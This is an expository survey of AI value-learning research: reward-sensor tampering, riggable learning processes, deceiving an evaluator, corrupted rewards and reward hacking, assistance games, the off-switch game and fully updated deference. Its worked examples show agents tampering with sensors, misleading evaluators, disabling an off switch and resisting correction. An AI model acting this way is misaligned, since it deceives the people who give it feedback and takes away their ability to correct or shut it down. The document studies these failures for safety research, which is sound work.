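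Ordinary training can produce a two-model learner. In the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, a commenter describes a system in which an estimator infers rewards from behaviour by a fixed rule, and an actor learns in the real world to maximise the estimator's final estimate. The actor learns more during training but the estimator doesn't, so the actor can discover acts that mislead the estimator. The commenter prefers a single policy that maximises expected reward under the prior. Such a policy may still learn the wrong preferences, but it can't gain by misleading itself. Language models trained against a fixed reward model have the same division between actor and estimator.

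### A constraint in place of the full mapping

Including the sensor in the mapping solves the chess example, but Everitt and Hutter doubt that designers could do this in practice. The designers would have to specify how the sensor distorts the reward in every state. If the learner represents states as activity in a neural network, the designers may be unable to tell which patterns stand for a tampered sensor. A designer who did have the full mapping could simply make the learner maximise the expected inner reward.

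Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the two models and forbid any action that makes them disagree. Write P_pred(r | s) for the predicted probability of a reward, and P_int(r | s) for the probability that the interpreting model gives it, averaged over the prior for u. The learner may take an action only if

P_pred(r | s) = P_int(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. To check this, a designer only has to query the learner's probabilities, and needn't know what tampering looks like. Losing with the sensor stuck at 1 fails the test, because the two models give a reward of 1 probabilities of 1 and 1/3.

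The proof that this removes the motive to tamper is short. For any permitted action, the posterior probability that the learner expects to give u is

Σ_r P_pred(r | s) · P(u | s, r) = Σ_r P_pred(r | s) · P(u) · P_int(r | s, u) / P_int(r | s) = P(u) · Σ_r P_int(r | s, u) = P(u)

The second step uses the constraint to cancel P_pred against P_int, and the last step holds because probabilities sum to 1. The value of a permitted action then becomes

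V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · Σ_u P(u) · u(s)

The reward no longer appears in this formula, so the learner can't raise the value by changing the sensor. The learner still learns from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

The constraint works only if the two models agree whenever the sensor is sound. Designers can make them agree by using a few states in which they are sure the sensor is sound. If the predictive model predicts a reward of −1 in two thirds of honestly lost games, the first utility function in the chess example must have a prior of 2/3. With more candidate utility functions, each of these states gives several linear equations that the prior must satisfy.

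Everitt and Hutter tried this in a toy model with five situations, four kinds of sensor and ten candidate utility functions. The sensor could work, reverse the sign of the reward, or be stuck at −3 or 3, the lowest and highest rewards. Two well-chosen sound states were enough to recover the prior. A reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constrained learner was permitted only actions that left the sensor working.

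The constraint removes the learner's motive to tamper but doesn't detect tampering. Suppose the two utility functions in the chess example had equal priors, and the sensor swapped 1 and −1. In a lost game each reward would still have a probability of 1/2, so the action would pass the test. The learner would then infer the wrong utility function with certainty. The learner has no reason to prefer such a sensor, and Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors change only if the learner deliberately changes them.

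The test is also strict, since it forbids any action with even a tiny chance of breaking the sensor. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the models need only agree on average. They leave open how to extend the result beyond a single action and a single reward.

Some utility functions assign high utility to tampering. If the pool includes the utility function of a person who just wants the sensor to show high numbers, every reward fits it, whether or not the sensor works. If a learner believed this candidate was correct, neither a full mapping nor the constraint would stop it from tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a low enough prior may keep this candidate from mattering, or that designers could restrict the pool to utility functions that don't depend on the sensor's readings.

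### Conservation of expected evidence

The proof rests on a general property of Bayesian updating called conservation of expected evidence. If a learner uses one model throughout, the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its prior:

Σ_f P(f) · P(u | f) = Σ_f P(u, f) = P(u)

In the café, a learner that starts with equal odds will raise the probability that the person is a tea-lover to 0.73 if they choose tea and lower it to 0.27 if they choose coffee. It expects each choice with probability 1/2, so the average of the updated probabilities is 0.5, the same as the starting value. The learner can expect to learn a lot by watching the person, but it can't expect the probability to move in a particular direction. The tampering chess player breaks this rule, because it knows in advance that the probability of the second utility function will rise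 from 1/3 to 1.

Armstrong uses "motivated value selection" to describe an agent letting its present values influence which values it will acquire. In his example, an agent gives equal probability to the theory that only cakes are good and the theory that only deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which theory is right, and it will fully accept the answer.

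| How the agent evaluates its options | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| It judges its later act by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges its later act by the values it will then have, and thinks both answers equally likely | 2 | 1.5 |
| The same, but it already knows that the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which are worth 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The agent in the first row refuses to ask because its later self would act on values it doesn't fully share. If that later self bakes a cake, the present agent values the result at only 0.5. Dewey's formula corrects this mistake by using future values to evaluate acts, so the agent in the second row asks.

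The agent in the third row refuses again. It knows what the answer will be, yet its probability for each theory stays at 1/2 until it hears it. Conservation of expected evidence rules this out. An agent that is certain it will hear "cake" should already be certain that cakes are good, so it would bake one whether it asked or not.

Conservation on average is still too weak. Suppose the agent can produce three of the easy option but only one of the hard option, and will find out which is which before acting. If it doesn't ask about the theories, it will choose the easy option, which has a 1/2 chance of being the good one, and expect 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. If it asks, it expects to hear that the hard option is the good one, and it will then produce one good thing, worth 1. So it doesn't ask, even though the answer would leave the overall probability of each theory at 1/2.

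The answer does change the probabilities given a further fact. If cakes turn out to be easy, the probability that cakes are good falls from 1/2 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires conservation given any fact h:

E[P(u | h) after action a] = P(u | h)

Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets this requirement in general, and worried that it might be too strong to be useful. As an alternative, he proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, it receives a constant compensation, so that from then on it maximises

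v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

Suppose a machine that serves tea expects a utility of 10 if it continues, and 4 if someone switches it to coffee. After the switch, it is compensated for the difference and gets v − 4 + 10, where v is the utility it actually gets from coffee. This also averages 10, so the machine has no reason to cause or prevent the switch. But it also has no reason to prepare for its later values. The day before the switch, it would burn all the coffee beans to heat slightly more water for tea. The compensation controls only the machine's motives, and a designer still has to decide when its values should change and to what.

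### Learning that the learner can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties of a learning process, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions based on the learner's history.

- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the environment alone determines the probabilities of the reward functions, and the history only helps the learner work out which environment it is in. For a history h and environments μ, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).
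- A process is **unriggable** if the learner expects to end up with the same average reward function whatever policy it follows.

Every uninfluenceable learning process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts that parent's answer. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. The child always learns by the same rule, but whether that rule is riggable or influenceable depends on what the child believes about the parents.

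| What the child believes | Uninfluenceable? | Unriggable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | yes | yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | no | yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | no | no |

In the last case the child isn't learning anything, because choosing whom to ask means choosing the answer. In the middle case both parents offer the same odds, so the child can't make either answer more likely by choosing whom to ask. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of whichever reward function the chosen parent names, and no fact about that world determines which is right.

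An agent can have a reason to manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Either way, the agent has a probability of 1/2 of being rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As in Armstrong's example of the easy and hard options, the probabilities given a particular fact (here, the result of the toss) change, but their average stays the same.

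Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The counterpart may need strange reward functions. In the middle case above, if both parents would say "banker", it uses 1.5 times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. The two processes lead to the same behaviour, so the equivalence doesn't stop the chess player from reversing the rule.

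A learner with a riggable process may choose an option that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking the father would have been better under both functions, giving 10 instead of 9 under the banker's and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal learner never makes such a choice if its process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions will always lead an optimal learner to make one.

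To remove the influence, they propose a counterfactual rule. If a machine is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write on a note in an hour's time, it has an incentive to write the note itself. That incentive disappears if it is told to maximise the one the person would have written had the machine been switched off, because a note it wrote itself would be no evidence of what the person would have written. More generally, the designer picks a default policy and defines the right reward function as the one the machine would have learned by following that policy. This standard stays the same whichever policy the machine actually follows.

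The test used a small grid in which the agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table gives the average reward, judged by her answer.

| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
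| Both say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because it can't adopt the banker's reward function without hearing it. In the second case, it avoids both parents and takes the money, which it values at 5 because it gives each reward function a probability of 1/2 until it asks. In the third case, it asks the father because he is nearer. The counterfactual learner's advantage in this case depends on the designer's decision that the mother is the right person to ask.

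Bayesian value learning is uninfluenceable if the person's utility function is fixed before the learner acts and the learner uses the same model to predict feedback and to interpret it. The utility function is then a fact about the environment, and the learner's actions affect only how much it finds out about it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance. If the learner is meant to ask a parent, for example, they must define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

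### An agent with no reason to deceive?

The learner can also influence feedback by controlling what the person sees. Cohen (2019), in *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, describes an agent whose mapping takes this into account. An evaluator sees the same actions and observations as the agent and gives rewards. The agent assumes that each reward arises as follows:

1. The evaluator starts with a prior over the possible states of the world.
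2. They update it by Bayes' rule on the actions and observations so far, which gives a belief b.
3. They draw a state at random from b and report its utility as the reward.

For simplicity, suppose that utility depends only on the current state. The mapping is then

P(r | b, u) = Σ_s b(s) · [u(s) = r]

where the bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's belief plays the same part here as the sensor did in the chess example. The agent knows neither the evaluator's prior nor their utility function, so it considers every computable possibility for both and learns about them from the rewards. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the true states, whatever the evaluator believes about them.

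Cohen conjectures that this agent won't try to deceive the evaluator. Its utility depends on the state and not on the reward, so it gains nothing from a reward given in error. The agent can also learn more about the utility function from the rewards when the observations reveal more about the state, so it has a reason to keep the evaluator well informed.

Readers asked how the agent could deceive an evaluator who sees everything the agent sees. Cohen answered with an example in which the evaluator holds a false belief about one action. The agent can attempt something that leads to a good state, worth 10 per step, or a bad one, worth −1. Before the attempt, it can take an action that makes failure look like success. The evaluator sees this action too, but believes with probability 8/9 that it has no effect.

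Suppose an attempt normally succeeds half the time, but always fails after the deceptive action. When an attempt appears to succeed, the evaluator assigns probability 4/5 to a real success and 1/5 to a disguised failure. After the deceptive action, the rewards therefore average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 per step, although the true utility is −1. An honest attempt averages about 5 per step, because it brings 10 half the time and the agent can move to a state worth 0 after a visible failure. A reward maximiser would therefore deceive the evaluator, but Cohen's agent, which is almost certain of the utility function in this example, makes the honest attempt.

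Another example from the discussion shows how the agent learns. It can move to any state numbered from 0 to 10, and the evaluator wants either high numbers or low ones, with equal probability. Always choosing the same number has an expected utility of 0. If the agent first moves to 5, it gets a reward of 5 or −5 and learns from the sign which utility function is right. It can then move to 10 if the evaluator wants high numbers, or to 0 if the evaluator wants low ones. The expected utility of this strategy is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−5) = 5.

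One reader objected that people don't agree on what counts as deceiving a less capable evaluator, so it is unclear how anyone could show that a design avoids it. The reader also thought the evaluator was hard to define. Cohen replied that the agent needs no formal definition of deception or of the evaluator, because the evaluator can be a person who sits at a computer and enters rewards. This specifies where the rewards come from, but it doesn't show that the mapping describes them correctly. Cohen says that real people will not produce rewards in the assumed way. They may even have a reason to misreport rewards if they expect the agent to act on beliefs that differ from their own.

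The conjecture's second argument also has a limit. The agent values an informed evaluator only for what it can still learn from the rewards. Once the agent is nearly certain of the utility function, further rewards are worth little to it, and it would not keep the evaluator informed if doing so took any effort, unless the evaluator's utility function itself valued being informed. If the evaluator can never tell two outcomes apart, the ambiguity that Lang and colleagues described remains, however honest the agent is.

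### When some of the rewards are corrupt

A reward can be wrong without any tampering. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In another example, a house robot stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

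They describe each state s by a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. For corruption that can take any form, they proved the limit on worst-case regret that Armstrong and Mindermann later applied to planners. The proof pairs each world with a second one in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The learner must behave identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two always add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other.

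Everitt and colleagues prove that a Bayesian learner can do almost as badly as possible even when corruption is rare and good states are common. In their construction, at most two states are corrupt, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. After visiting every state, it settles in the one with the highest expected true reward. But in one of the worlds that fit the same observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, the learner then loses 0.9 per step forever. This can happen even if its posterior is correct given its prior, because it observes a state's reward only while it is in that state and so has no evidence about which states are corrupt.

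A learner can reduce this risk without better evidence if it optimises less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If high-reward states are common and at most a fraction p of all states are corrupt, its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √p)²

which is about 0.06 when one state in a thousand is corrupt. The random choice helps because the learner no longer heads straight for the state with the most inflated reward.

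Richer feedback can remove the problem. Suppose the house robot can also learn about one room's reward while in another, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. Each room has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts the signals it receives there.

| What the robot can observe | Signals in the kitchen | Signals in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
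|---|---|---|---|
| the reward of the room it is in | kitchen 0 | shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| the rewards of both rooms | kitchen 0, shower 1 | kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second row, any other answer would mean that both rooms were corrupt. Everitt and colleagues call such feedback decoupled. They prove that if at most q states are corrupt, a learner can find the true reward of every state in finite expected time, provided it can observe each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q states, a majority vote always gives the right answer. Under either condition, the learner's average regret per step falls towards 0.

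Kinds of feedback differ in how well they meet this condition. An ordinary reward signal always concerns the current state, so it meets the condition only if there is no corruption. Stories can describe almost any state, and the learner can receive them almost anywhere. People can carefully evaluate recorded situations once the machine is back in a laboratory where its sensors are known to work.

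Demonstrations fall in between, because a person's action shows only how they compare the states they can reach from where they are. In one example, a learner always misperceives the person's actions in a certain state, where the person seems to be trying to stay. Either the person wants to stay, or they want to leave and the learner's perception is corrupt. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the person's actions in other states don't help the learner tell which is true. If the learner assigns corruption the lower probability, it will stay in that state forever, even if the person wants to leave.

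The majority vote relies on the assumption that corruption depends on where the learner is when it receives the signal. Everitt and colleagues consider this assumption natural for faulty sensors, but say that human irrationality probably needs different ones. If the tea-lover with the coffee habit orders coffee in every café in town, a majority vote over evidence from all of them will still lead the learner to conclude that the person prefers coffee.

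## What changes when the person and the learner respond to each other?

A person who knows that a machine is learning from their choices may choose differently. They might pass up a coffee they would quite like because ordering it would mislead the machine about their preferences. Their choices then depend on how they expect the machine to interpret them. The designer can't treat the feedback mapping as a fixed fact about the person, because changing the machine may change the mapping.

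### A game with a shared payoff

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a machine. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ). The parameter θ describes the person's preferences, and only the person knows it. The machine has a prior over θ, and the person knows that prior. Researchers also call such games assistance games.

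The machine aims to maximise the person's reward, and it learns about θ only as a means to that. If it notices that someone needs coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The person also has a reason to teach the machine, because they share the same payoff, although teaching isn't part of the game's rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which both players choose their actions using only the current state and the machine's posterior over θ.

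In one example, a person and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A person who ignored the machine would make two of whichever item they value more, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A machine that expects this behaviour responds as follows:

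- After two paperclips, it infers that θ is above 0.5, with a mean of 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 67.5 on average, because 50 of each would be worth only 50.
- After two staples, it makes 90 staples for the same reason.
- After one of each, it infers that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, because 90 of one kind would be worth 45.

A person who foresees these responses gets a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ from making two paperclips, 92(1 − θ) from two staples, and 1 + 50 = 51 from one of each. One of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, for instance, the person loses 0.02 on their own turn by making one of each instead of two staples, but the machine then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

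So if the machine assumes that people act as though they were alone, people may have a reason to act differently. In this game, the machine wrongly infers that θ is exactly 0.5, but the mistake is harmless because 50 of each is the right response for every θ in that range.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. A person acting for themselves went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a person who was teaching visited the other good spots too, and the machine learned more from the teaching. The machine did best when it expected the person's choices to be moderately noisy. If it expected near-perfect choices, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

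Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation because it requires planning over every belief the machine might come to hold. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this computation by an exponential factor and removes the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger games this made solvable, the person still taught the machine, and the machine interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

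### Mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour, and the reverse

A machine may not know whether a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a literal person, who acts as though alone, with a teaching person, who chooses acts to inform a machine that assumes people are literal. In the paper's example, a machine must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person walks on the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teaching person always walks on the grass. If it may not, both walk on the pavement.

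Suppose the machine thinks it equally likely that the grass is forbidden or allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement. Its probability that the grass is forbidden rises to 1 / (1 + ½) = 2/3 if it assumes a literal person, and to 1 if it assumes a teaching person. The machine therefore learns too little if it takes a teacher literally, and infers too much if it mistakes a literal person for a teacher. The second mistake may leave it certain that the grass is forbidden when the person didn't mind walking on it and just happened to use the pavement.

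Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one. Write U(person, machine) for the shared payoff, with L for literal and T for teaching. Then

U(T, T) ≥ U(T, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, T)

The first and last inequalities hold because each machine is the best response to the kind of person it assumes. The middle one holds because a teaching person does at least as well with a literal machine as a literal person does. So the literal machine has the better worst case. Which machine does better on average depends on how many people teach and how bad each mistake is.

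*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a problem for the literal machine. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

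Suppose the robot gives the first shape a prior probability of 0.2. A literal person who wants the second shape is equally likely to start at the side or on top. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of the first shape only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the second shape. If the person starts on top, the robot rules out the first shape and again completes the second. So a person who wants the first shape can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that this happens whenever the prior for the first shape is below 1/3, even if the robot assumes a perfectly rational person.

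The problem disappears if both treat the first block as a message. A person who wants the second shape then starts on top, which costs them nothing, so a block at the side can only mean the first shape. With the same prior of 0.2, the average payoffs are:

| | Robot takes acts literally | Robot takes acts as teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Person acts literally | 1.6 | 1.2 |

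These numbers fit Milli and Dragan's ranking. But the literal robot gets 1.6 by always building the second shape, so people who want the first shape get 0. With the robot that takes acts as teaching, they get 2 whether or not they mean to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue on such grounds that this kind of robot gives people more control, even when it is wrong about their intentions. In this example, taking acts as teaching also gives the wrong shape to half of the literal people who want the second shape, because they start at the side.

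The guarantee applies only to games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling loses no reward. The paperclip game is not one of them, since the person with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 in reward to send the message.

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on demonstrations from 60 people, who moved through grids in which each colour of tile was either safe or cost 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned the points scored by a second person who would learn from their demonstration, and they often looped over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe. A machine that assumed the first group was teaching inferred the rewards significantly less accurately than one that assumed the second group was acting only for its own points.

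Even when participants were trying to teach, the literal machine did slightly better, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach, and found some evidence for this. But estimating each person's tendency to teach did not improve the inference. As with Shah and colleagues' learned planners, a more accurate model of people's behavior may not make it easier to infer their preferences.

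### Agreeing on what an act means

Two players who both want to communicate still need a shared code. In the café, ringing the bell could mean tea and staying silent could mean coffee, or the reverse. Either code works perfectly if both players use it and fails completely if they use different ones, and the person's tastes don't determine which code is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of policies for players who can coordinate in advance, but acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow a policy.

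*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who develop a code through repeated play. In each round, the person has a preference, which may have changed since the last round, and acts. The machine sees the act and responds, and both receive the reward. This is hard because each act has consequences as well as conveying information, and because there are very many possible codes. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies.

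Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. In their solution, the person rarely changes policy while the machine adapts quickly.

This falls short of value learning in two ways. The machine sees the reward after every round, which amounts to a direct report of the person's utility. The person must also follow an algorithm, so the guarantee doesn't cover people who choose their signals in their own way.

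### A reason to misreport

Sharing a payoff does not ensure honesty if the two players have different beliefs. An evaluator who thinks the agent's beliefs are wrong could choose rewards that lead the agent to act as the evaluator thinks best. Readers of *Not Deceiving the Evaluator* discussed this case, which Cohen's agent does not allow for because it assumes that the evaluator produces rewards in a fixed way.

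For example, suppose a person values tea at 1, water at 0.6 and nothing at 0. The machine estimates a 90 per cent chance that the kettle works, but the person thinks the chance is only 50 per cent. If the person reports their utilities honestly, the machine will try to make tea, because it calculates an expected utility of 0.9. The person expects only 0.5 from that attempt, so they would rather have water. If they report that tea is worth 0.6, the machine calculates 0.54 for the attempt and brings water.

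The person expects to gain 0.1 by lying. If the machine was right about the kettle, the lie leaves them 0.3 worse off, and either way the machine now has the wrong utility for tea. One reply in the discussion was that people would be wise to report honestly and not assume they have information the machine lacks.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that the person has no incentive to lie in the versions of the game it studies. In its model, people state preferences between acts rather than outcomes, so their answers already include their beliefs. The person in the example would honestly value trying to make tea at 0.5 and fetching water at 0.6, so the machine would bring water. Asking about acts removes the reason to lie, but it also keeps the machine from using its better knowledge of the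 kettle.

### Why an uncertain machine would accept an off switch

Assistance games also offer an argument that uncertainty can keep a machine under human control. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, a machine has a plan whose utility U is known to the person but not to the machine. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the person decide. A rational person lets the plan go ahead if U is positive and switches the machine off if U is negative. The machine's expected utilities are then:

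- carrying out the plan at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so letting the person decide is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the machine thinks that U could be positive or negative. The gain over the better alternative is

Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

In the earlier example of the machine with muddy wheels, crossing the rug is worth 1 if the person doesn't mind the mud and −1 if they do. If the machine assigns a probability of 0.7 to the person not minding, the expected utility is 0.4 for crossing and 0.7 for letting them decide, so Δ is 0.3.

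Real people sometimes make the wrong decision. Let p be the machine's probability that crossing is good, with p at least 0.5, and let q be the probability that the person decides correctly. Letting them decide is worth

p·q − (1 − p)·(1 − q) = p + q − 1

and crossing at once is worth 2p − 1. The machine therefore defers only if q > p, meaning that it expects the person to be right more often than its own best guess. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, q is 0.73. At p = 0.7 the machine still gains 0.03 by deferring, but at p = 0.75 it crosses without asking.

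Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same trade-off for a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π'(U)] − |μ| · P(the person overrules the machine's best guess)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, and π' is its slope. The first term is large if the machine is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on U. The second term is what the machine would lose if someone overruled it equally often but at random. Deferring is sometimes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

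In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would then often propose the wrong plan.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the off-switch problem as a game of incomplete information. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational people in that paper always choose what is worst for them, and instead study people whose reasoning is limited. They prove that such people keep control only if the machine represents its uncertainty about their utility. A reward model that gives each answer a single score doesn't represent this uncertainty.

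### Fully updated deference

The machine has less reason to defer as it learns. With a perfectly rational person, the gain from deferring in the rug example falls from 0.3 at p = 0.7 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. With the noisy person, the gain disappears by p = 0.73. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* acknowledges that uncertainty about utility matters only while the machine can still learn about it.

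A machine that foresees its own learning may resist even earlier. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. Suppose the machine could watch the noisy person for a few weeks and then judge correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the delay loses no value, disabling the switch and waiting is worth 0.7 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.69, while letting the person decide now is worth 0.43, so the machine would disable the switch.

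Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the machine's posterior is right, the person benefits from being ignored, because they would make more mistakes than the machine. But the posterior may converge on something the person doesn't want.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is uncertain only about which colour that is. When people try to switch it off, it expects a better result if it resists, finds out the colour and makes the paperclips.

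The article includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of both 2016 papers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell objected that a machine could become so sure about paperclips only if its prior gave everything else a probability of 0. A machine with a broad prior would converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Continuing to observe people is also a plan, and the machine would submit it for approval unless it was certain the plan was harmless.

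Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring before it is certain, once it expects more evidence not to be worth gathering, and then maximises the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. It can foresee this and protect itself now. He accepted that a rule for learning human preferences could be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he expects that any rule people can currently state would lead to an average far from what they value, and that the machine would not let them correct the rule.

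The ambiguities in earlier sections support part of this reply. A person who can't tell two kinds of successful installation apart can't use the off switch to show which they prefer. The machine may therefore stay uncertain forever and still have no reason to defer.

Russell also argued that a slightly wrong utility function would be good enough, since people would still get nearly all the utility they could have had. This is right if the error is small everywhere, because maximising a learned function that is never off by more than ε loses at most 2ε. But a function could be accurate for familiar outcomes and badly wrong for ones that only a powerful machine could bring about. In that case ε would be large, and the bound would allow a large loss.

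Some researchers want machines that accept correction so that nobody has to solve value learning completely. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that uncertainty about utility can't provide this, because the uncertainty no longer makes a machine accept correction once it has updated on all the evidence. Somebody must still write down a learning procedure that would find the right answer with unlimited data, which is the difficulty he had posed as the easy goal inference problem.

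Defenders of assistance games reply that the prior is then at fault, not the deference. If the prior includes the true utility function and the machine reasons well, they argue, the machine is right whenever it refuses to be switched off. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

That limit may be far away. According to Christiano, Russell thinks cognitive science might keep pace with AI, so that the best available prior would always be good enough. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the method only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

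### Errors that remove the deference

A machine with a mistake in its code may never defer to the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a person recommends an action and the machine then decides. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which, so its value is either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54.

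The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, but it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, because it calculates that this beats the safe action for both values of θ. In the 5 per cent of cases where the machine is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. Even with the best possible outcome in every other case, the average payoff is −1.05.

Carey then adds an off button and several common remedies:

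| Design | What the faulty machine does when the button is needed | Can the person achieve a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey the button | ignores it | no |
| A fixed rule makes the machine obey the button | stops | yes, for example 0.9 |
| The same rule, but the machine can avoid situations with a button | avoids them | no |
| The same, with a large reward for stopping | stops, but so do sound machines | no, the average is 0 |
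| The same, with compensation for stopping, if avoiding the button costs a little | stops | yes |
| The same, with compensation, if avoiding the button brings a small gain | avoids it | no |

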